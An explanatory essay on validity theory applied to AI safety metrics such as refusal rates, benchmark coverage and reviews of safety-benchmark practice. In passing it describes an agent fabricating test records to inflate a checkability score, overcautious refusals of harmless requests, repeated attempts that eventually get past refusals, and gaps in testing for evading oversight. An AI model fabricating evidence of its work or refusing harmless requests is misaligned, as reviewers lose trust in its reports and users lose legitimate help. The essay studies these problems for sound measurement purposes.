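# Construct, content, concurrent and predictive validity of AI safety metrics

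## What does it mean for a safety score to be valid?

In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, validity is how well the evidence supports the interpretation of a score. The same question arises for AI safety metrics, which turn an AI system's behaviour into numbers such as a refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) or an attack success rate (the share of attempts to trick a model into misbehaving that work). *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) observes that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of legal compliance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are based on such scores.

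Suppose a tester sends a chat model 200 harmful requests and counts 184 refusals, a rate of 92%. The previous version refused 168 of the same requests, or 84%. The tester wants to report that the new model is safer.

That sentence needs much more support than two counts. The scoring rule has to count real refusals and exclude apologies followed by the harmful instructions. A model's answers vary between runs, but a second run should still give roughly the same figures. The 200 requests have to represent the harmful requests people actually send, including those in other languages or spread over several messages. Refusing also has to be the behaviour that matters. A model that refused every request, including a question about which household cleaners not to mix, would score 100%. And the eight-point gap has to hold after release, when some users will try harder than the tester did to get harmful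 answers. A sceptic could challenge any of these points, and the tester would need different evidence to answer each one.

### The basic terms

A *construct* is an attribute that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, here the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". They gave constructs meaning through statements that a person who has the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a stated probability. For a model, the statement might be that it will decline a request for working malware with a probability of 95%. "Safety" is a much wider construct than "tendency to refuse", and the tester's sentence moves from the narrow one to the wide one.

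A *benchmark* is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, such as the 200 requests and the rule for what counts as a refusal. An *item* is one prompt, task or scenario in the benchmark, such as a request for an email that would trick a pensioner into revealing her bank details. A *criterion* is an outcome or accepted measure, obtained independently of the score, that is used to check it, such as the number of harmful answers reviewers find in a month of real conversations. *Reliability* is how consistent a score is when the measurement is repeated, so a model that refuses 92% of the requests on Monday and 91% on Tuesday has a fairly reliable score.

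*Rank correlation* expresses, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far two measures put the same models in the same order. Spearman's version, for data without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures. If three models come first, second and third on refusal rate but second, first and third on another measure, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Researchers call the set of models over which they compute such figures a model panel.

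### Four kinds of validity

The American Psychological Association (APA) published its *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques* in 1954, after a committee had spent four years on what test developers should investigate before they publish a test. The committee distinguished content, predictive, concurrent and construct validity because people use tests for "several types of judgment" (quoted in Shepard, 1993, *Evaluating Test Validity*), and each type calls for a somewhat different validation.

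To establish content validity, the investigator defines a universe of possible items and shows that the test samples it systematically. For the refusal rate, the 200 requests should cover the whole range of harmful requests in due proportion. If 150 of them concern weapons and none concerns self-harm, a model can score high without being tested on a large part of the construct.

To study predictive validity, an investigator gives the test, waits, obtains an independent criterion on the same subjects and computes the correlation. For a safety metric, this could mean checking whether models with higher refusal rates before release give fewer harmful answers in the following months. The test itself may be of no interest. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something the block test predicts. Similarly, a company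 choosing between chat models cares about their answers to 200 artificial prompts mainly as a way to predict how the models will behave after release.

Concurrent validity involves the same kind of correlation, but the test and criterion are measured at about the same time. It matters most when one measure will replace another, such as when a school replaces dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. A safety team might want to know whether a cheap automatic refusal score ranks models in the same order as a slow specialist review done the same week.

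According to Cronbach and Meehl, construct validity matters when nobody accepts any criterion or universe of content as entirely adequate to define the quality being measured. For a safety score, establishing it means checking whether evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than, for example, a tendency to refuse requests that contain certain words.

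Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how to investigate what a test measures with a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. For someone who only wants to predict sweating, the coefficient and a description of the study are enough. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition. They suppose that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible. Anxiety would account for the positive correlations, and the negligible ones make ambition an unlikely explanation.

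If a refusal benchmark measures a tendency to refuse harmful requests, its scores should correlate with other measures of that tendency (convergent evidence) and much less with measures of something else, such as general capability (discriminant evidence). Another check is to compare known groups, meaning groups already expected to differ. Thurstone and Chave supported their scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and non-churchgoers scored differently on it. Researchers could similarly score a model before and after training that teaches it to refuse. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against the benchmark's validity, although finding one would not show what else the training had changed.

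A measure has face validity if it appears to measure what it is claimed to measure. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* treats face validity as a judgement from "appearances" alone.

A measure can be valid without resembling what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the expansion of a column of mercury does not look like an index of hotness. People first trusted it because it moved with what they felt by touch. They then found that different observers agreed on the readings and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then the human sense of temperature, the original criterion, had become a minor and rather poor source of evidence. Automatic safety scores are now judged against human review of transcripts, much as the thermometer was first judged against touch. When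 the two disagree, the reviewers may be wrong, but a safety score would have to reveal regularities that human review cannot, as the thermometer did for touch, before it could take precedence.

### From four kinds to one

Before 1954 most testers had a simpler idea of validity. According to Shepard, from about 1920 to 1950 they judged a test by its correlation with some outside criterion, and in 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". This view lost support for two reasons. The criterion may itself be a bad measure, and any better criterion used to check it would need checking too. A correlation can also arise for the wrong reason. Shepard repeats an example from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion, in which arm length correlated with packing speed on an assembly line only because the examinees sat at an arbitrary distance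 from their materials.

Construct validity was the committee's main response. Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman first worked out the idea while considering how the proposed rules would apply to projective techniques, such as inkblot tests, where usable criteria are scarce. Lee Cronbach and Meehl then developed it in their 1955 article, where they cautioned that their reading was not "official". The article groups predictive and concurrent validity as "criterion-oriented" procedures.

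That grouping became official in stages. *History of the Standards*, from the American Educational Research Association, APA and the National Council on Measurement in Education, lists a companion volume for achievement tests in 1955 and a joint document that replaced both volumes in 1966. The 1966 edition merged predictive and concurrent validity into criterion-related validity, which left three kinds. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (Shaw and Crisp, 2011) reports that the 1974 edition again listed four. But the threefold scheme of content, criterion and construct became so habitual that in 1980 Guion mocked it as a "holy trinity", complaining that testers took it on faith that the three were separate ways to establish validity and that any one was enough. Shepard says that in practice one camp defended achievement tests by their content while another defended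 selection tests by their correlations.

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, argued in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and that it requires several lines of evidence. In his 1989 chapter, which became the standard reference, he defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. In a later article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he called the division of validity into three types "fragmented and incomplete".

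On this definition, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so "a valid benchmark" is shorthand at best. The refusal rate might be good enough for comparing two versions of a model but useless for deciding whether to release either. Because Messick's definition also includes "actions", showing that a score predicts an outcome isn't enough to justify acting on it. Shepard's example is the school readiness test. Even if its scores predict how children do in kindergarten, a school that uses them to hold low scorers back a year still has to show that those children benefit from the extra year. The comparative studies she cites found no academic benefit and some emotional harm. Using a refusal threshold to decide whether to release a model likewise involves a claim that holding back the models below it prevents harm.

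The 1999 and 2014 editions of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* follow Messick in treating validity as one thing. They replace the old kinds with five sources of evidence:

- Evidence from test content concerns how well the items represent the construct.
- Evidence from response processes concerns how test-takers arrive at their answers and whether scorers apply the intended criteria. For an AI benchmark it includes whether an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, responds to the substance of an answer or to its tone.
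- Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the items relate to one another as the construct implies.
- Evidence from relations to other variables takes in convergent and discriminant evidence as well as correlations with a criterion, present or future.
- Evidence from consequences concerns what happens when people use the scores. A bad outcome counts against an interpretation only if someone can trace it to a fault in the measurement, such as a neglected part of the construct.

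Some theorists still dispute whether consequences belong in that list. The older names are still used, although the theory behind them has been superseded. Caban, writing about AI agents, treats content and criterion validity as parts of construct validity. The names are mostly harmless as labels for kinds of evidence, provided nobody treats them as alternatives to one another.

### Reliable and still invalid

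Reliability is the easiest of these properties to check because it needs no criterion, only another run of the benchmark. It is also easy to mistake for validity. In the invented data below, a program scores five models' answers to the same harmful requests and counts any answer that contains an apology as a refusal. Human reviewers then read the answers from the first run and record how often each model gave usable help.

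| Model | Refusal score, first run | Refusal score, second run | Answers with usable harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 95% | 30% |
| B | 91% | 92% | 8% |
| C | 84% | 85% | 22% |
| D | 77% | 76% | 5% |
| E | 70% | 71% | 12% |

No score moves by more than one point between the runs, and the order of the models stays the same, so the rank correlation between the runs is 1. By this test the score is extremely reliable. The reviewers' findings rank the models D, B, E, C, A, from least to most harmful. The refusal score ranks them A, B, C, D, E, so the rank differences for models A to E are 4, 0, 1, 3 and 2. The squared differences add up to 30, which gives ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. Model A apologises and then helps, while model D declines in plain words that the program does not recognise. A hundred more runs would measure each model's rate of apology very precisely, but they would not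 improve the measurement of its tendency to refuse.

The correlation of −0.5 also calls for some caution. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 54 of those would give a correlation at least that far from zero, so a panel this small can't establish that the score tends to rank models in reverse. The reviewers' reading of Model A is stronger evidence because it shows the fault in the scoring rule directly.

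Real benchmarks have had faults of this kind. Caban cites an examination of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. An agent that does nothing would get the same score on every repetition.

Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to simulate the customer, and Caban reports a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The calibration errors were worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for those of Standard American English. Judges who all read the same distorted conversations can agree perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence of how the agent would perform with real customers.

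Caban also proposes a rule of thumb for how such faults combine. For illustration, if an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal in task generation, 80% in simulation and 75% in judging, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, overall. He offers this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and he could not estimate the judging factor for any of the benchmark configurations he examined. The rule is useful as a warning that a sound final stage cannot repair a bad first one.

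Reliability still matters because it limits how valid a score can be. If a model's refusal rate varied between 60% and 95% from day to day, a single measurement could not track its tendency to refuse or much else.

### An invented example: the checkability score

A reader can often tell at a glance whether a model has refused a request. Much of the work that people now want to measure is harder to inspect. An agent may spend hours editing files and running programs, then hand over a written record for a reviewer to check. The *checkability score* is a hypothetical metric for that situation, used only in worked examples. Nobody has built it, and all its figures are made up.

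The score rates from 0 to 100 how well an agent's written record lets a reviewer verify its work. An LLM judge reads the record and awards up to 25 points for each of four features:

- the record lists the actions the agent took;
- each claim about a result points to evidence that the reviewer can open;
- the important steps contain enough detail for someone to repeat them;
- the agent reports its errors and the parts it left undone.

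Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a payroll program, and its record of the work gets a checkability score of 70. The record earns 25 points for listing every change, 20 for linking most of its claims to test results, 15 for describing the tests, though too loosely for anyone to rerun them all, and 10 for including only one of two failed attempts.

A company might read that 70 in several ways, each with a different criterion. At its most modest, it might conclude that a reviewer can verify a fair part of the work from the record, and the criterion is reviewers' success in verifying the claims. More ambitiously, it might expect the audit effort, the time or work a reviewer needs to check what the agent did, to be lower than for a record that scored 40. The criterion is then reviewers' hours. The company might even take a high score as a sign that the payroll program is less likely to fail next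 month, in which case the criterion is later failures.

The score is also vulnerable to fabrication. An agent could write a neat account of tests it never ran, with links to result files it had made up. A judge that reads only the record might award 95 points on every pass, and a reviewer would discover the fraud only by rerunning the tests.

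## What must the authors of a new safety metric show, and what do they show in practice?

A tester who publishes a new refusal score has to give people reason to believe it measures a tendency to refuse harmful requests. How much evidence is enough depends partly on one's theory of validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three such theories. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning, but the theories apply just as well to the refusal score of the model that refused 184 of 200 harmful requests.

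### Three accounts of validation

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of stated relations among constructs and between constructs and things people can observe. The tester starts by writing those relations down. For a tendency to refuse harmful requests, they might include:

- models that have more of it refuse more requests in a second, independently written set;
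- training a model to refuse increases it;
- it has little to do with skill at arithmetic;
- it stays much the same when users write in Swahili instead of English.

The tester then checks these expectations on a panel of models. If the results fit, that is evidence that the score measures the construct the network defines. A tester who left out the line about Swahili would be measuring a slightly different construct under the same name.

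*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a more demanding standard: a score is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. A thermometer meets it because temperature is real and makes the mercury expand. For the refusal score, the tester would need to find something inside the models that produces refusals, even if the score correlated highly with human reviews. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of AI models, might identify a component that makes a model comply with harmful requests when suppressed and refuse to share a cake recipe when amplified.

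In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane, who built on Messick's work, treats validation as an argument about whether the evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score. For the refusal score, the argument would go from the transcripts to a count of 184 refusals, from these 200 requests to harmful requests in general, from test conditions to real conversations, and from expected behaviour to a decision about release. Each step needs its own support, but someone who only wants to report the count needs to support only the first.

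The same score can be valid on one of these accounts and not on another. Suppose the refusal scores fit the whole network, but researchers discover that one model refuses by matching forbidden words while another refuses by predicting harm. On the network account, the tester can keep using the score until some expected relation fails. On the causal account, the score never measured a single attribute. On Kane's account, it may still be good enough for some uses and not for others.

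Suppose the same mechanism drives refusals in every model. On the causal account, that settles whether the metric is valid, and whether a company should release every model that scores above 90% is a separate question. Messick and Kane would consider that decision as part of validating the metric. Critics, including Borsboom, object that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone has established it.

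### The case for the network

Freiesleben prefers the network account, partly because he sees larger problems with the other two. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave as if it did. Interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as recalling the location of Paris or adding numbers. Kane's approach avoids the question of whether such attributes exist, but Freiesleben thinks it does little to clarify what a construct such as reasoning or morality means. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

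Freiesleben also has a practical argument. Psychologists find it hard to test the same people on many constructs, so their networks tend to be simple. Running another benchmark on the same model is easy. He proposes a design in four steps:

1. Researchers define the network, including the tasks that make up the construct and its relations to other constructs.
2. They build a benchmark for each task and check its content and its agreement with other measures.
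3. They combine the task scores, compute them for many models, and compare the correlations with what the network predicts.
4. They resolve any conflicts by revising the benchmarks or the network.

Borsboom and his co-authors had already objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition.

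Results that contradict the network are harder to interpret. If refusal scores correlated 0.6 with arithmetic, the benchmark might contain requests that only capable models understand, or it might have been wrong to expect a lower correlation, because more capable models may be better at recognising harm. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But a tester can always defend a bad benchmark by revising the network, which is a good reason to write down the expected correlations before seeing any results.

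His case is weaker for safety metrics than for reasoning, where he can borrow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported map of human abilities from narrow tasks to a general factor. He offers no equivalent for refusing harmful requests, so a tester would have to build much of that network from scratch. He also concedes that the network account would benefit from Kane's tradition if attention shifted to the legal or ethical implications of scores, and companies already use safety scores to justify releases. Causal evidence may be easier to find for refusal, because it is a much narrower behaviour than reasoning. A tester can combine the accounts, using the network to define the tendency to refuse, interpretability to test whether a common mechanism produces it, and a Kane-style argument to connect the score to a decision.

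### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim someone wants to make. The further that claim goes beyond what the evaluation measured, the stronger the justification has to be. One example is whether strong maths performance indicates broad reasoning ability or "just math test-taking skill". Freiesleben classes the framework as mainly inferential, like Kane's, with networks added for complex constructs. In *From Measurement to Meaning*, a talk on the same framework, Koyejo (2025) says people can begin with a claim and look for the evidence it needs, or begin with a measurement and ask which claims it can support.

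The tester's 184 refusals could support at least three claims, each more ambitious than the last.

The claim "the model resists these 200 prompts" describes only what happened in the test, so an accurate scoring rule and consistent results are enough to support it. The prompts do not have to represent anything else, and the claim would still be true even if the developer had trained the model on them.

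If the claim is that **"the model refuses harmful requests,"** training on the test requests would be a serious problem, because the model might have learned to refuse those 200 and little else. If the 200 were a random sample of all harmful requests, a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 87% to 95%. But if the tester picked them because they were easy to find, that interval would not apply to the requests left out. The claim is also about a construct, so it needs convergent and discriminant evidence.

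Even a perfectly measured refusal rate supports only a small part of the claim that a model is safe to deploy. Suppose the model will have a million conversations a month and one in a thousand contains a harmful request. At a refusal rate of 92%, it would answer 80 of those 1,000 requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the answers could do, since a rude poem matters less than instructions for making a poison, and on what the same people could find elsewhere. Users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Real attempts are not independent, so the tester would need to study repeated attacks directly. The tester would also need evidence about harms unrelated to refusal, such as confident but wrong medical advice, and evidence that release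 decisions based on the score lead to better outcomes.

### What benchmark authors report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often language model benchmarks come with such evidence. The study started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that were plainly off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

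The reviewers filled in a codebook for each article, with questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. Some of the main results were:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| Authors present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Authors compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
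| Authors compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first two figures make current practice look better than it is. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, citing "harmlessness" as an example from alignment benchmarks. They also accepted weak evidence of construct validity, such as a statement that a benchmark's design captured users' intentions better, which is a reason to expect validity but not a test of it.

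Comparisons with real use were rarer still. Bean and colleagues' codebook records only 23. Their main text reports that 31.2% of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, but most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves, of which the codebook records 119. A realistic task is good evidence of content validity, but it can't show whether scores agree with what happens outside the benchmark.

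The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only about 36 of the benchmarks (8.1%) concerned alignment, so the results describe language model benchmarks in general better than they describe safety metrics. A separate review of 210 safety benchmarks provides more direct evidence on safety metrics.

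Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations. For the refusal score, these would mean roughly the following:

- Define the phenomenon, including whether a warning followed by partial help counts as a refusal.
- Measure only that phenomenon. A model that garbles the required answer format has not refused.
- Sample the requests so that they represent the whole space of harmful requests.
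- If the requests come from an older benchmark, report its weaknesses and compare results on both.
- Check whether models have seen the requests in training, and keep some of them private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
- Read the 16 answers that were not refusals and look for what they have in common.
- Justify each choice between the definition and the final claim.

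They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite construct separately. This matters for refusal because a model's refusals of weapons requests and of fraud requests may not reflect a single tendency. An audit of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has examined this possibility.

Their example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators, illustrates the reasons for their sampling advice. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Harmful requests copied from an old benchmark could have similar quirks, such as always stating the harmful purpose openly.

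The checklist is mainly a guide to good design and honest reporting. It would improve most benchmarks, but developers could meet every item without comparing their scores with a later outcome. A tester who wants to claim that a refusal score predicts harm after release still has to compare refusal scores with the harm that follows.

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from a well-designed benchmark. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 measures to prevent this. Their BenchRisk score multiplies the severity of each failure by its likelihood, which starts at 1, and credits a benchmark for reducing the product. For example, they assign a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access cuts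 the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, had the highest average, 74 out of 100, though some of BenchRisk's developers also worked on AILuminate. Most benchmarks scored badly on longevity, often because their developers had published the test items so that others could replicate the results. The severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and five raters who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. The only comparison with outcomes covered how quickly models caught up with people on seven benchmarks, too few to support a conclusion.

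### The Offloading Score

Some authors organise their evidence by type of validity. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) introduce a metric for how much of a person's work on a task goes to an AI tool. They worry that overreliance can leave people unable to understand or check what the tool produced.

The metric starts with a recording of the person's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, which software turns into a list of *n* steps. For each step that involved the AI tool, a language model writes out the steps an average person would have taken without it. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these human ones gives a longer, imaginary workflow of *m* steps. The offloading score is the fraction of steps saved:

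offloading score = (m − n) / m.

Suppose a programmer completes a task in ten steps, two of them with AI, and each of those two would have taken four steps without it. The imaginary workflow without AI has 8 + 8 = 16 steps, 6 more than the actual one, so the score is 6/16, or 0.375.

Padmakumar and colleagues define content validity as whether a metric captures the construct it is meant to measure, and they test whether the imaginary human steps are plausible. Twenty participants each rated five steps written for their own workflows. Over 85% of the steps got at least 3 out of 5, which the researchers count as plausible, although 3 is the midpoint of the scale. Over 60% got a 4 or 5. In a separate test, the imaginary workflows resembled real human workflows for the same task more than those for other tasks (p ≈ 10⁻⁶).

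Both tests are useful, but neither shows that the number of steps is right, and the score depends only on that number. A workflow could closely resemble what people do and still contain twice as many steps. Content validity in the classical sense would require defining all the cognitive work involved in programming and showing that the steps cover it in the right proportions. But an hour spent designing a database and a minute spent renaming a file could each count as one step. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that steps may miss effort that an observer can't see.

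For **construct validity**, they test whether the score changes when, and only when, it should. When they replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps with the imaginary human ones, the average score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%. The formula makes a fall almost inevitable. In the example above, replacing one of the two AI-assisted steps raises *n* from 10 to 13 and leaves *m* at 16, so the score drops to 3/16. The test mostly confirms that the software works as intended, and it can't show that steps saved are a good measure of cognitive effort.

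The score also changed little when Padmakumar and colleagues used a different language model, altered its reasoning effort or paraphrased some of the steps. In classical terms, this is evidence of reliability. They cite Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 article for this approach, but that article is about convergent and discriminant validation. They do have some convergent evidence, since the offloading score correlated strongly with simpler measures of AI use, but they report it in an appendix and don't include it in their argument for construct validity.

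To test criterion validity, the researchers ran an experiment, because there was no accepted measure of reliance to compare their score against. Forty freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. That group did score higher, at 0.451 against 0.308 (p = 0.018).

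This is probably the best evidence in the paper, but a time limit is expected to cause reliance, while a criterion in the classical sense would be an independent measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl would have treated the result as evidence of construct validity, because it confirms a prediction from the network around reliance. The label "criterion validity" may lead readers to assume that the score agreed with an accepted measure of reliance.

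The experiment offers weaker support for the claim that the offloading score beats existing measures. The share of code written by AI was also higher in the one-hour group (0.152 against 0.052), but not significantly so (p = 0.072). Padmakumar and colleagues report a correlation with the time limit of 0.37 for the offloading score and 0.17 for the AI code share. With 40 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.07 to 0.61, which includes 0.17. The p-value and correlation reported for the AI code share are also inconsistent, since a correlation of 0.17 with 40 participants would give a p-value of about 0.29, not 0.072.

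The paper does compare its offloading score with an independent outcome, though it doesn't call this criterion validity. After the task, participants answered ten questions about how their own application worked, and a language model checked the answers against the code. If heavy reliance harms understanding, people with higher offloading scores should do worse. The correlation was −0.145, which is too weak in a group of 40 to distinguish from zero. It strengthened to −0.440 when the authors excluded about 30% of participants, a cluster with fairly high reliance and good understanding. Removing these people was bound to make the correlation more negative, because they most contradict the expected pattern. Five of the 11 people in the cluster said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves, and the authors suggest that this group was using the tool to learn. That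 may be right, but they formed the idea after seeing the data. To test it, researchers would need to identify the learners among new participants before measuring their understanding.

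## Does the metric cover everything it claims to measure?

The refusal test's content validity depends on whether its 200 requests are a fair sample of the harmful requests people could send. *Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (Haynes, Richard and Kubany, 1995) defines content validity as the degree to which the elements of an instrument are "relevant to and representative of the targeted construct" for a particular purpose. Elements include anything that can affect the result, so an AI benchmark's elements include its instructions and scoring rule as well as its items.

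Haynes and colleagues mention the purpose of an assessment because a depression questionnaire, for example, may cover enough for brief screening but not for planning treatment. Similarly, 20 harmful requests might show that a model's safety training has failed completely, but they couldn't show which kinds of fraud the model will help with.

### Drawing up a blueprint

Suppose a tester wants to measure *harmful compliance*, the rate at which AI agents carry out harmful tasks that users give them. The figures in this example are invented.

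The tester first defines the domain as requests in English for an agent's help with fraud, hacking or stalking. The definition must also settle borderline cases, for example by including requests to guess an ex-partner's password but excluding requests to recover the user's own.

Next, the tester divides the domain into *facets*, the ways in which items differ that might change the result. One facet is the type of harm. Others are whether the user reveals a plan over several messages and whether the agent has tools, such as a browser and an email account, that let it do the harm itself. Topic labels alone can hide such differences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and role-play.

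The tester then weights the facets. Weighting by frequency, which logs of real conversations can help to estimate, might give most of the items to petty scams and almost none to attacks on hospitals. Weighting by severity would do the opposite. Neither choice is neutral, so the tester has to state and defend it. Here, the tester gives fraud 50% of the items, hacking 30% and stalking 20%. The tester also wants 60% of the items to take multiple turns and 75% to involve tools. Multiplying these weights gives a plan for 200 items, known as a *test blueprint*:

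| Type of harm | Single turn, no tools | Single turn, tools | Multiple turns, no tools | Multiple turns, tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 100 |
| Hacking | 6 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 60 |
| Stalking | 4 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 200 |

Multiplying works only if the mix of turns and tools is the same for every harm. If stalkers nearly always need an agent with tools, the tester should set the cells for stalking directly.

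The tester now samples requests for each cell, and a panel of experts can check that they belong there. It is better to collect a large pool of requests for each cell and draw from it at random than to use whichever are easiest to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that Bean and colleagues found the latter practice, called convenience sampling, in 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

A cell with only a few items can't support a separate conclusion. An agent that complies with half of all single-turn, no-tool stalking requests has a 1 in 16 chance of refusing all four in the table. A tester who wants a separate result for stalking can write more stalking items and give each one less weight in the total.

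The last step is to record what the test leaves out. This test omits weapons, self-harm and other languages. It also omits instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for the agent to read, and harm that an agent does without being asked.

The blueprint can change the score a lot. Suppose an agent complies with 5% of single-turn requests without tools, 10% of those with tools, 20% of multi-turn requests without tools and 40% of those with tools. Its expected score on the planned test is 24.5%. If the tester instead used 160, 20, 20 and 0 items respectively, the expected score would be 7%. The agent and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, and either score could be highly reliable.

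### Missing and irrelevant content

The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) lists two major threats to construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means a test misses important aspects of the construct. In the version that scores 7%, the tester has no multi-turn items with tools, which are the kind the agent does worst on. *Construct irrelevance* means a test measures more than the intended construct. If a user asks an agent to "kill" a frozen program and the scorer counts this as harmful compliance, the score partly reflects the agent's willingness to do ordinary computer maintenance.

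Haynes and colleagues also warn that a measure can include every facet of a construct but weight them disproportionately. For example, a questionnaire on panic attacks could have three items on fear of dying and only one on cardiovascular symptoms, so its total would mostly reflect fear.

A test with poor coverage can still predict an outcome. In another of their examples, a system for observing how couples communicate leaves out important aspects of how they speak, yet might still predict whether they stay married. Similarly, the 7% might correlate with later failures even if it doesn't measure harmful compliance in general.

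*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked for missing content in real benchmarks. Its domain was the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers should evaluate according to the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act. A language model sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories. On a sample of 597 questions, its agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The model assigned no questions to evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, and only five to autonomy.

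Some categories looked well covered only because they contained irrelevant material. The largest, "tendency to hallucinate", included 88,648 questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues explain that a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination, although a model may get a date wrong only because it lacks that information. They also found 6,649 MMLU questions under "process multiple modalities", which means handling images or sound as well as text. Most of these were text-only, such as geometry questions that described a diagram in words.

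The zeros are easy to overinterpret. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, and MMLU alone supplied 59% of the questions, so it is not surprising that they found none about evading oversight. Caban cites the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", which six benchmarks can't establish. The low counts in other categories also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues found only 31 questions on offensive hacking, but they did not include Cybench, which consists of hacking tasks.

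### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues offer a better guide to safety benchmarks. They searched papers from machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for titles or abstracts containing "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". After removing irrelevant papers, they coded the benchmarks in batches. Once they had coded 160, they found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, and they stopped at 210. One researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

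Their main findings on coverage and scoring were:

| Practice | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail results | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 | 68% |
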